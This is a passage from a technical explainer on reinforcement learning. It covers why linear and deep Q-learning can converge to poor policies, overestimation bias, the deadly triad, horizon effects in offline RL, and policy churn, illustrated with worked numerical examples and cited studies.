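- No feature is a weighted sum of the others, and features and rewards are bounded.
- The step sizes shrink at a rate that meets the same two conditions as in Watkins and Dayan's proof.
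- The matrix A_π is positive definite for every greedy policy π.

The theorem also assumes that each state sampled from the replay buffer comes from the long-run distribution of a recent policy, but a real buffer holds a short record of correlated states.

Under these assumptions, the parameters stay bounded with probability 1 and converge to an invariant set of the differential inclusion. Each point in an invariant set lies on a solution that stays in the set for all past and future time. The set must also be connected, and any two of its points must be linked by pieces of solutions with arbitrarily small jumps between them. The set can be a single attracting point or a point on a boundary. Different runs may converge to different sets, and the theorem does not cover the quality of the policies there.

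The fourth assumption holds for linear Sarsa whenever the first one does, but it can fail for Q-learning. When it fails, the theorem applies only to runs whose parameters stay bounded.

Gopalan and Thoppe identify four possible limits in the three-run problem, though they don't formally prove that there are no others. Three are the endpoints of the three runs. The fourth is an unstable point on another boundary, and random noise would eventually push the parameters away from it.

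The theorem allows Q-learning to have a single limit where the greedy policy is bad, and this happens in another of their two-state problems. Q-learning converges to the same point from any starting parameters, and the greedy policy there is the worst of the four. With the published numbers, that policy returns −4.36 from state 1 and −1.86 from state 2, while the best policy returns −0.34 and 0.72. Some parameters make the best policy greedy, but updates on the data it generates move the parameters out of that region. Here γ is 0.75 and ε is 0.1, so neither a distant horizon nor a lack of exploration explains the result.

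In tabular Q-learning, the data also changes abruptly whenever the greedy policy changes, yet the algorithm converges to the optimal Q-values. Gopalan and Thoppe prove this with the same method. In a table, the largest error in any Q-value shrinks along every solution of the differential inclusion, whichever policy is generating the data. With linear function approximation, the largest error is not guaranteed to shrink, because an update that corrects one Q-value can make another worse.

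### Delusional bias

Tyler Lu, Dale Schuurmans and Craig Boutilier described a related failure in 2018, which they called delusional bias. Q-learning calculates its target as if the agent will take the action with the highest estimated value in the next state. With function approximation, there may be no greedy policy that takes both that action and the one being evaluated. The target is then based on a return that the agent can't obtain.

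Suppose a car can stay behind a truck and finish the trip with a return of 6. If it changes lane, it reaches a second situation where staying in the new lane returns 10 and changing lane again returns 2. The best plan is to change and then stay, for a return of 10. But the approximator has only one weight, shared by both situations, for how much better changing is than staying. The greedy policy therefore can't follow the best plan, because it must either change lane in both situations, for a return of 2, or stay in both, for a return of 6.

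While the car's greedy policy is to stay, it reaches the second situation only through exploration. From those few visits, it learns that staying in the new lane returns about 10. This value becomes the target for the first lane change, and it is higher than the 6 for staying behind the truck. Nearly all of the car's data come from the first situation, so the shared weight rises until changing lanes has the higher estimated value there. The car then changes lanes in both situations, and its return falls from 6 to 2.

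The car now reaches the second situation on almost every trip. Changing lane there turns out much worse than staying, so training on the new data lowers the shared weight, and the car goes back to staying behind the truck. The second situation becomes rare again and the cycle repeats. Collecting more trips doesn't help, because the estimate of 10 is correct for a plan that the car can't carry out.

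This example needs bootstrapping, because the misleading value of 10 enters through the target. Young and Sutton connect delusional bias to their own examples, which don't need bootstrapping. In both cases, adjusting the estimates to suit the current policy also changes the estimates of other actions. After the next greedy step, the estimates no longer fit the policy the agent is following.

### Why bounded parameters do not imply a good policy

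For decades, the main theoretical worry about linear Q-learning was that the weights might diverge, growing without limit. In 2024, Sean Meyn proved that under a suitable exploration rule, the weights eventually stay within a fixed bound with probability 1. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) then calculated how quickly this happens in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*.

Liu and colleagues' agent uses an ε-softmax policy. It takes a random action with probability ε and is otherwise more likely to choose actions with higher Q-values. The policy rescales the Q-values when the weights become large, so that growing weights don't make the agent's choices increasingly abrupt. Their proof doesn't use the target networks, weight limits or near-optimal exploration policies that earlier proofs often relied on.

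With step sizes that shrink like 1/t, and suitable settings for exploration, they prove that after enough updates

E‖w_t‖² ≤ B₁‖w₀‖² / (t + t₀)^c + B₃

where w_t is the vector of weights after t updates, and B₁, B₃, t₀ and c are positive constants. The first term fades as training continues, so the starting weights eventually stop mattering. B₃ doesn't fade. It depends on the discount factor, the numbers of states and actions, and the sizes of the rewards and features. For Q-learning with a table, Liu and colleagues prove a stronger result, in which the distance to the optimal Q-values itself shrinks to zero.

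Tightening a bound on the weights' distance from the origin would not rule out any greedy policy. The greedy regions are cones, so the greedy policy depends only on the direction of the weights, and even a very small ball around the origin contains weights for every greedy policy the approximator can represent.

The three-run problem illustrates this, although it uses a different exploration rule. The optimal parameters are at a distance of 1 from the origin, the trap is at about 0.64 and the oscillating endpoint is at about 1.09. An engineer who monitored only the size of the weights could not tell which run had succeeded.

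*A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives conditions for a stronger conclusion. It models each Q-learning update as multiplying the error, which is the difference between the weights and a fixed solution θ*, by a matrix that depends on the current greedy policy. The joint spectral radius of these matrices is the fastest rate at which long products of them can grow, in any order. If it is below 1, the error shrinks under any sequence of policy switches, apart from the effects of noise. The paper derives a bound on the error after any finite number of updates.

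This condition excludes problems where different runs end at different points, since every run must approach θ*. It doesn't guarantee that the greedy policy at θ* is any good. In Gopalan and Thoppe's worst-policy problem, every run also approaches a single limit. Convergence makes the outcome predictable, but engineers still have to measure the return of the resulting policy.

### How far the linear results carry over to large networks

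Neural networks can learn their own features, so they need not group states as badly as these examples do. Young and Sutton tested this by giving DQN a state representation in which no two states look identical. A network with four hidden units learned to perform well on all three problems, although it was very slow in the worst case. A network with two hidden units was too small to represent every value, and it behaved differently on each problem:

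- On the oscillating problem, the two actions' estimates converged to nearly the same value, and the policy kept switching.
- On the problem with two resting points, many runs first approached the worse policy, but all 30 eventually reached the better one.
- On the worst-case problem, 23 of the 30 runs ended with estimates that favored the worse policy, and the other 7 oscillated.

The linear theory predicts the first and third results fairly well. It doesn't predict the escape from the worse policy in the second, and Young and Sutton couldn't tell whether that escape reflects a general property of DQN or something specific to their setup.

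Gopalan and Thoppe also trained DQN with a neural network on randomly generated problems with 10 states and 10 actions. More than half of the runs ended with a worse greedy policy than they started with, and in about 20% it was significantly worse. The starting policies came from random networks and should be easy to beat, so these results suggest that many runs learned almost nothing, which poor tuning could explain. Gopalan and Thoppe acknowledge that objection. Their linear examples are stronger evidence because the equations show the cause.

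*On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), however, proves convergence for a version of DQN with a replay buffer, a target network and epsilon-greedy exploration in which ε decreases over time. The linear counterexamples show that DQN's components can't guarantee a good policy for every approximator, but they don't imply that a particular large network will fail.

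Large networks change their greedy actions constantly. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied these rapid changes in agents that play Atari games and doubted that classical policy oscillation explains them. Classical oscillation arises when the approximator can't represent the value functions it needs, but their networks should have been large enough to represent any value function reasonably well. If limited capacity were the cause, larger networks should also change their policies less, but networks with more or wider layers changed them more. Switching to linear function approximation sharply reduced the changes.

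This is good evidence that most of the switching in those agents has another cause. It is weaker evidence that oscillation can't occur in large networks, because Atari games are unusually small environments. Young and Sutton note that a game typically takes up 2 to 4 kilobytes, while the agents that play it can have more than a million parameters, or over 4,000 kilobytes. By contrast, no network can represent every road, vehicle and driver a self-driving car might meet. The network has to treat some different situations as similar, and the car's own driving determines which of them appear most often in the data.

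## How errors in bootstrapped targets limit the benefit of more data

Even a network large enough to tell every road apart would learn from targets that it partly computes itself, r + γ max_b Q(s′, b). A new transition gives the car another accurate reward, but the rest of the target is only as accurate as the current Q-values.

### How the maximum favors overestimates

Suppose staying in lane and changing lane are each worth exactly 10 in some state, but the car estimates them at 9.5 and 10.5. The two errors average zero, but the target uses only the maximum, 10.5. With γ at 0.99 and no reward in between, the target for the previous state is 10.395 instead of 9.9, so the car learns a value for that state that is 0.495 too high. That value enters the target for the state before it, and so on. If no other errors intervene, the value of a state 100 steps earlier is about 0.18 too high.

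To find the average effect, suppose the two estimates have independent Gaussian errors X and Y, each with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The larger error is

max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2

The term (X + Y)/2 averages zero. The difference X − Y has a standard deviation of √2 σ. The average absolute value of a zero-mean Gaussian error is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so |X − Y|/2 averages σ/√π. The maximum is therefore too high by about 0.56σ on average, although neither estimate is biased.

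If this happens at every step, the overestimates add up. Let *b* be the average overestimate once learning has settled. Each target inherits *b* from the next state and adds another 0.56σ, and the discount applies to both:

b = γ(b + 0.56σ)

With γ at 0.99, *b* is about 56σ, so errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 could raise every value by 5.6. This calculation assumes that all actions are equally good and that errors are drawn independently at every step. Real actions usually differ in value, which reduces the bias, but having more actions increases it. With ten equally good actions, the maximum is too high by about 1.54σ.

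Overestimates change decisions only when they are larger for some actions than for others. Suppose one road leads to a state with a single action worth 10, and another leads to a state with ten actions worth 9 each. If σ is 1, the highest of the ten estimates averages 10.54, so the car tends to prefer the worse road. More data helps here, because four times as many independent observations halve σ. That average then falls to 9.77, and the car usually chooses the better road. But more data helps only with random errors, and errors that come from shared parameters may not shrink at all.

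### Double Q-learning and its limits

In 2010, Hado van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning, which keeps two sets of estimates, Q_A and Q_B, and trains them on different transitions. To update Q_A, it chooses the next action with Q_A but takes that action's value from Q_B:

r + γ Q_B(s′, argmax_b Q_A(s′, b))

Here argmax means the action with the highest estimate. The two sets swap roles when Q_B is updated. If their errors are independent, an action that Q_A overrates by chance is no more likely than any other to be overrated by Q_B, so the bias disappears when the actions are equally good.

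When the actions differ in value, double Q-learning tends to underestimate instead. Suppose one of two actions is better by one standard deviation (σ). The worse action then has the higher Q_A 24% of the time, so the average estimate is 0.24σ below the value of the better action. The ordinary maximum would be 0.20σ too high on average, so double Q-learning has the slightly larger bias here.

In 2016, van Hasselt, Arthur Guez and David Silver adapted the method to DQN by using the current network to select the action and the target network to evaluate it. The target network is an older copy of the current one, so the two share many errors. When both overestimate an action's value, the target is still too high. Double Q-learning also still bootstraps, so the remaining errors spread to earlier states.

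### The deadly triad

Bootstrapping can also make value estimates grow without limit, even when the targets don't take a maximum over actions. This can happen when bootstrapping is combined with function approximation and off-policy data, a combination researchers call the deadly triad.

A standard example has one parameter, *w*. The approximator gives one state the value *w* and the state after it the value 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct value of *w* is zero. If the learner trains only on the transition between these two states, each update is

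w ← w + α(γ · 2w − w)

With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, each update multiplies *w* by 1.098. After 100 updates, *w* is more than 11,000 times its starting value. Training on more copies of the recorded transition makes the estimates worse, even though the transition is accurate.

Removing any part of the triad fixes this example:

- With a table, each state has its own entry, so raising the estimate for the earlier state doesn't raise its own target.
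- With complete returns as targets, the target is always zero and *w* shrinks towards it.
- With on-policy data, the learner also trains on what happens after the later state. If the episode ends there with no reward, that update multiplies *w* by 0.6, which more than cancels the growth.

DQN has all three parts, since its replay buffer is full of transitions from older policies. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018), van Hasselt et al. examined how often this causes trouble in practice. They trained many variants of DQN on Atari games, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1 and γ at 0.99. No true Q-value could then exceed 100, so any higher estimate had to be wrong. The estimates didn't grow without bound in any run, but they passed 100 in many. They did so less often when a separate target network computed the targets, or when the targets included several observed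 rewards before the bootstrapped estimate. Agents with impossible estimates also tended to play worse.

### When a billion transitions are not enough

If random errors were the only problem, enough data would solve it. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this with offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed dataset. They used datasets of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions. The largest was about 1,000 times the usual size for such research.

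They chose four simulated robotics tasks that need long sequences of correct actions. In one, a robot arm moves eight cubes into place. In two others, the arm presses buttons to solve the puzzle Lights Out, on boards with 20 and 24 buttons. In the fourth, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze. Park and colleagues removed several other difficulties, such as learning from camera images and reaching goals unlike those in the data. They then compared four algorithms:

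- Flow behavioral cloning imitates the recorded actions and learns no values.
- Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns Q-values but builds its targets only from actions in the dataset.
- SAC+BC is an actor-critic method that penalises the actor for departing from the recorded actions.
- Contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) learns which goals tend to follow each action, without bootstrapping.

None of the four algorithms solved all the tasks, even with a billion transitions. All of them failed completely on the task with eight cubes, and on the others, success often levelled off far below 100% as the dataset grew. The same algorithms generally improved with more data on easier versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, where the data came from the same scripts. This makes poor coverage or a programming error a less likely explanation for the failures on the harder tasks.

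Park and colleagues trained on every dataset for 5 million updates. With 1,024 transitions per batch, the learner saw each transition in the largest dataset only about five times, so too little training could also have limited its performance. *QTOP* (2026), a study of humanoid robots that learn to track recorded motions, fits a scaling law in which a larger dataset increases one part of the error unless computation also grows. But when Park and colleagues trained SAC+BC five times longer on the largest datasets, performance improved significantly only on the maze task. Networks with up to 591 million parameters, 35 times the original size, helped on some tasks but didn't master them, and performance sometimes fell.

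### One-step and 64-step targets

Park and colleagues suspected that errors were accumulating over the horizon, the number of steps needed to complete the task. They tested this on a simulated combination lock with H states in a row and two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses 1 point at every step until it reaches the end.

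They compared standard DQN with a version that uses n-step targets. An n-step target adds up *n* recorded rewards before it bootstraps:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ max_b Q(sₙ, b)

where sₙ is the state reached after *n* steps. On a lock with 512 states, one-step DQN passes value information from the end to the start through about 512 bootstrapped targets, while 64-step DQN needs only about 8. The datasets covered every state and action evenly, so the agent never lacked data about the correct action.

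As Park and colleagues lengthened the lock from 256 to 4,096 states, the performance of one-step DQN fell faster than that of 64-step DQN. Both fitted their own targets about equally well, but the Q-values of one-step DQN were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the end of the lock. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target-network updates helped one-step DQN little or not at all, while 64-step DQN did much better with the original network. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a much larger network with a very low learning rate might still make one-step DQN work, but they argue that needing so much computation would itself be poor scaling.

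Replacing one-step with n-step targets in SAC+BC substantially improved results on many of the robotics tasks, with the same network size. This is good evidence that bootstrapping causes part of the plateau. It can't be the whole explanation, because behavioral cloning doesn't bootstrap and also levelled off. On the eight-cube task, the improvement came from splitting the policy into one part that sets intermediate goals and another that reaches them. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, combines such a policy with n-step targets. It was the only approach to make real progress on all four tasks, but it didn't fully solve them, and in some cases its success still didn't rise steadily with dataset size.

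### Why a small training loss can hide a large value error

Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, derive how these errors add up. They consider a fixed policy that follows a chain of states with no randomness and no discounting. The residual at step *t* is the difference between the estimate and its one-step target:

e_t = Q_t − r_t − Q_{t+1}

The true values satisfy the same equation with a residual of zero. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the residual e_t is the value error at step t minus the value error at step t + 1. If the value at the end is known exactly, the value error at any earlier state equals the sum of the residuals from there to the end.

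Training minimises the square of each of these residuals separately, so the loss can be low while their sum is large. If each residual is 0.1 and they all have the same sign, a state 1,000 steps from the end has an error of 100. If their signs are random and independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error is 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.2. Discounting limits the growth to a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps.

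Longer targets reduce the number of residuals in the sum, but they also include the consequences of the recorded actions. Suppose a driver in the data hesitates for a few seconds before overtaking. A one-step target can ignore the hesitation, because it bootstraps from the action the learner's own policy would take next. A 64-step target includes the time the driver lost, as though the learner would have to hesitate too. Xu and colleagues combine the two effects in an approximate formula for the squared error at the start of a task with H steps:

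(H/n) L + (1 − 1/n)² H² A²

L is the average squared residual, and A is the average value lost per recorded action compared with the policy the learner is evaluating. With 1,000 steps and residuals of 0.1, one-step targets give an error of about 3.2. If every recorded action is as good as the policy's own, 64-step targets reduce this to 0.4, assuming residuals of the same size. If recorded actions lose an average of 0.01 points each, that error rises to almost 10. Ten times as many recordings of the same driver would not change A, so they can't remove this part of the error.

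Xu and colleagues' method, HQL, decides at each recorded action whether to extend the target. An imitation policy proposes several alternatives, and the Q-network estimates the value of each one and of the driver's recorded action. If the recorded action is valued at least as highly as the best alternative, the target continues through it. Otherwise, the target bootstraps at that point.

Experiments with HQL on the combination lock, with 512 to 4,096 states, compared clean data with data in which some recorded actions had been replaced with wrong ones. On clean data, the error of one-step learning grew about a thousandfold between the shortest and longest locks. Residuals of a constant size could explain at most an eightfold increase, so the residuals must have grown much larger too. 64-step learning avoided this growth on clean data, but its error rose sharply once any actions were wrong.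 On the corrupted data, HQL had a lower error than both at every length.

On six groups of simulated robotics tasks, HQL reached an average success rate of 74%, compared with 49% for the best fixed-length method, which used 8-step targets. HQL's success rate was 40% after learning from the fixed dataset alone, and it rose to 74% over a further million steps in which the agent collected its own data. About 77% of HQL's targets covered one step, 17% covered two, and none covered more than six, so most of its advantage came from choosing which targets to extend.

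Xu and colleagues also adapted HQL to eight longer manipulation tasks, where it reached 82%, compared with 53% for 100-step targets and 46% for 200-step targets. On three of these tasks, the fixed-length methods barely improved or got worse while collecting new data. Each method had only one training run per task, so these differences are less certain. HQL also uses the Q-network to select which recorded actions to include in the target, so it can include a bad action if the network overestimates that action's value.

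### Where value-based methods gain from more data

Other experiments show clear gains from more data, including one where value-based learning benefited more than imitation. *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) started with robot policies trained on 5 to 100 human demonstrations, which succeeded 30% to 65% of the time. In each of 10 to 20 rounds, each policy attempted its task 200 times without being updated, and the researchers then retrained it on all the data collected so far.

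Dong and colleagues compared three ways of learning from attempts at six simulated tasks, including lifting objects, stacking blocks and turning a pen in a robotic hand. Plain imitation copied every attempt, including the failures, and did worst. Filtered imitation copied only the successes and often improved at first before levelling off. Value-based learning trained a Q-function on all the attempts and generally did best. When they varied the number of attempts per cycle, value-based learning also gained the most from larger batches, improving significantly on all but one task. A Q-function can learn from a failed attempt which actions led towards the goal and which led away, while filtered imitation discards the whole attempt.

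The gain depended on how the robot used its Q-values. In the successful version, an imitation policy proposed several actions and the robot took the one with the highest Q-value. When Dong and colleagues instead trained the policy itself to favor high-valued actions, repeated data collection didn't improve it on any task. The difference may arise because an imitation policy mostly proposes actions similar to those in the data, so the robot chooses among fewer actions with badly estimated Q-values.

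Dong and colleagues also tested the successful version on a real robot arm that had to pick up a roll of tape and hang it on a hook. The arm started from five demonstrations, and three rounds of 30 attempts raised its success rate by 30%, while filtered imitation brought no improvement. These tasks are much shorter than Park and colleagues' hardest ones, so the two studies are compatible. Both found that value-based methods can benefit from more data when the task is short enough.

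In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) asked whether small experiments can predict how much data a learner will need in larger ones. They studied three algorithms on 12 simulated control tasks. All three have a separate actor, but their critics learn from bootstrapped targets, as DQN does. The agents collected new data as they learned, unlike those in Park and colleagues' experiments, so an agent that overrated an action could try it and record the result.

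The main variable was the updates-to-data ratio *u*, the number of training updates per new transition. Rybkin and colleagues found that the data needed to reach a chosen return J follows

D_J(u) ≈ D_min + (β/u)^α

where D_min, β and α are constants they fitted to the experiments. More updates reduce the amount of data needed, but never below D_min. On the four tasks from the OpenAI Gym benchmark, their fit implies that eight updates per transition instead of one cut the data requirement by about 55%. The formula also predicted results at ratios that they had left out when fitting it.

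This works only if engineers adjust other settings too. Otherwise, a higher ratio can make performance worse, because the network overfits to the stored transitions and becomes less able to learn new targets. Rybkin and colleagues therefore reduced the batch size and learning rate as the ratio rose. For a simulated running cheetah, the recommended batch size fell from 560 at one update per transition to 208 at eight updates.

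*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) extended the formula to include network size. On average across four tasks, the extended formula's predictions of how much data was needed were off by 10% for the settings used in the fit, 15% for settings between those and 18% for settings outside that range.

Fu and colleagues also found more direct evidence that poor targets limit learning. In small networks, larger batches reduced the error on the training data but often increased it on transitions held back for testing. To find the cause, they trained a separate network to predict the main network's targets without influencing them. Even a large separate network had high errors on the held-back transitions when the main network was small, but small separate networks could learn the targets of a large main network quite well. The quality of the targets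 mattered more than the capacity of the network fitting them.

Larger networks helped here much more reliably than in Park and colleagues' experiments. The difference might come from the tasks or from the agents' ability to collect new data, but neither study isolates the cause.

### How a rising average can hide falling policies

A formula for the data needed to reach a return of 700 does not imply that the agent stays above 700 afterwards. Rybkin and colleagues make this distinction in their appendix when describing how they processed the learning curves. They averaged the returns over runs with different random seeds, then applied isotonic regression, which replaces a sequence of numbers with the closest sequence that never falls.

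For example, suppose the average returns at five successive checkpoints are 400, 720, 600, 690 and 800. Isotonic regression replaces both 720 and 600 with their mean, 660, which gives 400, 660, 660, 690 and 800. This removes the 120-point drop and moves the checkpoint at which the curve first passes 700 from the second to the fifth.

Rybkin and colleagues acknowledge that real returns can fall after reaching a target and that the processed curve will then differ greatly from the true one. They consider this acceptable because they want to predict the minimum data needed to reach the target, and their predictions still hold at larger scales. This is reasonable for planning a training budget, but it means the smooth curves aren't evidence that policies improve monotonically. In one analysis, they also left out runs with periodic network resets, because returns were lower just after each reset.

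Averaging can hide drops even without isotonic regression. Suppose each of ten runs follows a trend that rises by 40 points per checkpoint, but falls 300 points below it at one of ten checkpoints, a different one for each run. The average is then always 30 points below the trend and rises by 40 points per checkpoint, even though each run drops 260 points from the previous checkpoint when it falls below its trend.

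Regular trends can hide reversals in other quantities too. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) studied an actor-critic method called A2C in two game-like environments. Their formulas predicted the performance of training runs with up to 100 times as much computation. In one environment, however, the best network size did not grow steadily with the computing budget when budgets were small, and they left the smallest budget out of some fits. They conclude that "global trends can mask non-monotonic local dynamics". Their performance measure also compares only the final policy from each run, so it cannot show drops during training.

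## How neural network updates change decisions in states they did not use

A training step on a Q-network typically uses a few dozen transitions, but it adjusts parameters that all states share. It therefore also changes Q-values in states outside the batch, and sometimes changes the greedy action there. For example, training a driving policy on a dry motorway can change its decision on the same motorway in the rain.

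### What one gradient step does to another state

The gradient of a Q-value, ∇Q(s, a), has one number per parameter, which gives how fast the Q-value rises as that parameter increases. Training on one transition moves the parameters by αδ∇Q(s, a), where α is the step size and δ is the target minus the current estimate. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, derive the effect on any other state s̄ and action ā:

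change in Q(s̄, ā) ≈ α δ [∇Q(s̄, ā) · ∇Q(s, a)]

The dot product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds the results. It is large when both Q-values depend strongly on the same parameters. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it is accurate only for small steps. For a batch, the change is the average of this expression over its transitions.

In a Q-table, each entry is its own parameter, so the product is zero for any two different entries. With linear function approximation, the gradient is the fixed feature vector φ(s, a), so the product stays the same throughout training. In a neural network, the gradients depend on the current parameters, so two states that barely affect each other early in training can affect each other strongly later.

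Suppose a car's network has three parameters and trains on one lane change on a dry road. Its estimate is 8, the target is 10 and α is 0.1.

| Estimate | Gradient | Product with the dry-road gradient | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lane, dry road | (1, 2, 0) | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Changing lane, rain | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| Staying, rain | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The step halves the error on the dry road. It also raises the estimate for changing lanes in the rain by 0.6. The estimate for staying was only 0.4 higher, so the car now changes lanes in the rain, even though it has no new information about rain.

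This spread also makes networks useful. If the car had been underrating lane changes in the rain too, the same step would have improved both estimates. Without any spread, the car would have to learn every combination of road, weather and traffic separately.

### Nine percent of decisions in one update

Schaul and colleagues measured how often this reverses decisions. They defined the change between two policies in a state as

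W(π, π′ | s) = ½ Σ_a |π(a | s) − π′(a | s)|

where π(a | s) is the probability of action *a* in state *s*. For two greedy policies, W is 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. Its average over the states the agent meets in training is therefore the fraction of states where the greedy action changed. Policy churn is rapid change of this kind, much of it without any effect on the return.

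Schaul and colleagues used the target network, a copy of the agent's Q-network, to measure how a single update changes greedy actions. One update after the agent makes the copy, the two networks differ only by that update, so the researchers could simply compare the networks' greedy actions on states from the replay buffer.

One study tested two agents on 15 Atari games, with three runs per game. DoubleDQN, the version of DQN with double Q-learning, had 1.7 million parameters and trained on 32 transitions per update. R2D2 had 5.5 million parameters and a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier frames. It trained on 2,560 transitions per update and gathered data from 192 copies of the game in parallel. On average, one update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. DoubleDQN's buffer holds a million transitions, so an update on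 32 of them changed the greedy action in roughly 90,000 of the stored states.

Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states. Their guesses ranged from one to a million, with a median of 1,000, but the measured number was about one.

DQN makes around ten million updates in a full training run. At a rate of 10% of states per update, it changes its greedy action about a million times in the average state. By contrast, exact planning methods on small grid worlds changed the greedy action about once in the average state over a full run. A network learning to recognise handwritten digits changed its label for the average image about ten times.

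Churn continued after learning had levelled off. In Pong, where the final policy was arguably optimal, each update still changed about 5% of greedy actions while the score stayed flat. Low churn didn't mean a run had succeeded. In Freeway, the two runs that collapsed to a score of zero had much less churn than the one that reached a high score.

### Which parts of the agent cause churn

Each new policy changes the data for the next updates, but this is not the main reason the network's actions keep changing. Schaul and colleagues trained DoubleDQN normally for 50 million frames, then froze a copy of the policy and used it to generate all further data. The network still in training kept changing its actions at a similar rate.

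Bootstrapped targets also change as the network learns. Schaul and colleagues replaced them with Monte Carlo returns, the complete returns the frozen policy obtained, but churn again stayed high. In these experiments, only switching to linear function approximation substantially reduced churn.

Redundant actions do not explain the agent's switches. In Pong, for example, R2D2 chooses among 18 actions, though only moving up, moving down and standing still matter. If this redundancy were the cause, most switches would be between equivalent actions. They were not, even when the researchers gave the agent three identical copies of every action.

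Small action gaps did contribute to churn. Advantage learning, an update that lowers the estimates of actions that already look worse, widened the gaps and substantially reduced churn. This fits the rain example, where staying would still have had the higher estimate after the step if it had started 0.7 ahead.

The researchers also built an agent one component at a time on Catch, a small game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball. Exact value iteration changed the action in an average of only 9% of states in total before reaching the optimal policy. Of the components they added, function approximation was most closely associated with high churn. Wider layers increased churn in the most DQN-like version but reduced it in a simpler version without a replay buffer.

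Schaul and colleagues concluded that churn probably requires both a network in which every update can affect every state and a noisy learning process. The noise can come from small batches, large step sizes, unreliable targets and uneven data. In Catch, gradually reducing the step size to a tenth of its starting value lowered the churn that remained after the agent had learned the game. The explanation is plausible, but they did not separately measure how much each source of noise contributes.

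### Does churn help or harm learning?

An agent that keeps changing its greedy action tries many actions without any deliberate randomness. DoubleDQN normally takes a random action 1% of the time after an initial period. Schaul and colleagues removed those random actions, and the agent still performed well in many games. They then restored the random actions but let the target network choose the others. That network stays fixed for 7,500 updates at a time, so the agent no longer acted on most of the changes in its greedy action, and performance fell in some games. When they removed both sources of exploration, performance collapsed in most games.

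This is strong evidence that churn can provide exploration, but the agents needed only a little churn. They kept most of the benefit when the network that chose actions was refreshed about every 1,000 updates. DQN changes its policy far more often than this kind of exploration requires.

Schaul and colleagues also argued that much of the churn is harmless because many different policies have the same value. They define a policy's null space as the set of policies that match its value in every state. For example, a character that is already falling may land in the same place whichever button the agent presses, and a player may reach the same square by going up then left or left then up. In Catch, churn late in training was concentrated in states where the action gap was zero, and the agent changed its critical actions less and less often.

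The evidence that switches are harmless is weaker in the Atari games, where most switches were between actions with different immediate effects. Such actions could still lead to the same return, because an agent often has time to correct a wrong move. But Schaul and colleagues inferred this from flat scores and didn't measure how each switch affected the return.

Tang and Berseth hold that churn harms learning because its effects accumulate. They distinguish value churn, a change in Q-values outside the batch, from policy churn, a change in actions outside the batch. In an actor-critic method, the two form a loop:

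- Updating the critic changes its Q-values in other states, and updating the actor changes its actions there.
- The changed Q-values push the actor in a different direction, and the changed actions alter the values in the critic's targets.
- The next updates train on these altered quantities and cause more churn.

They call this loop the chain effect. DQN has no separate actor, so value churn can change its greedy actions directly. In DoubleDQN, the current network also picks the action whose value enters the target, so a change in the greedy action can alter the next target as well as the agent's next action.

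The derivation shows that churn changes later updates, but not that it makes them worse. In two actor-critic methods, Tang and Berseth even found that policy churn on states outside the batch moved the actor, on average, towards actions that the critic valued more highly. They caution that this apparent improvement may not be real, because the critic's values also churn.

### Reducing churn with CHAIN

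To test whether churn causes harm, Tang and Berseth developed CHAIN (Churn Approximated Reduction). It draws a second, reference batch from the replay buffer and adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

L_total = L_Q + λ × average of [Q_t(s̄, ā) − Q_{t−1}(s̄, ā)]²

L_Q is the ordinary loss on the training batch, Q_t is the current network, and Q_{t−1} is the network one update earlier. The average covers the reference batch, and λ is the weight of the penalty. CHAIN partly reverses the change that the last update caused. Limiting the change from the next update would be ideal, but the learner doesn't have those updated parameters yet.

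In the rain example, the last update raised the estimate for changing lane from 9.6 to 10.2. With λ at 1 and the same step size, a step on the penalty alone lowers it by 0.24 to 9.96, so the car goes back to staying in its lane. The step also lowers the dry-road estimate by 0.36, from 9 to 8.64. The penalty acts on useful generalisation as well as harmful interference, so it can slow learning as well as stabilise it.

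Tang and Berseth tested CHAIN with DoubleDQN on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. With ordinary DoubleDQN, more than 20% of greedy actions had changed within 20 updates. CHAIN reduced this share significantly. Over six runs per game, DoubleDQN with CHAIN also learned faster and reached higher final scores, with the clearest gains in Asterix and Seaquest.

They also applied a version that penalises policy churn to PPO, which limits how far each update moves action probabilities. PPO enforces that limit only on the states in its batch, and churn can break it elsewhere. Wider networks had more policy churn, and CHAIN helped them considerably on three simulated walking tasks:

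| Task | PPO | PPO, four times wider | PPO with CHAIN, four times wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,238 | 3,014 | 4,917 |
| Humanoid | 1,620 | 2,998 | 4,831 |
| Walker2d | 3,317 | 3,795 | 4,668 |

These are mean final returns over six runs of 10 million steps each.

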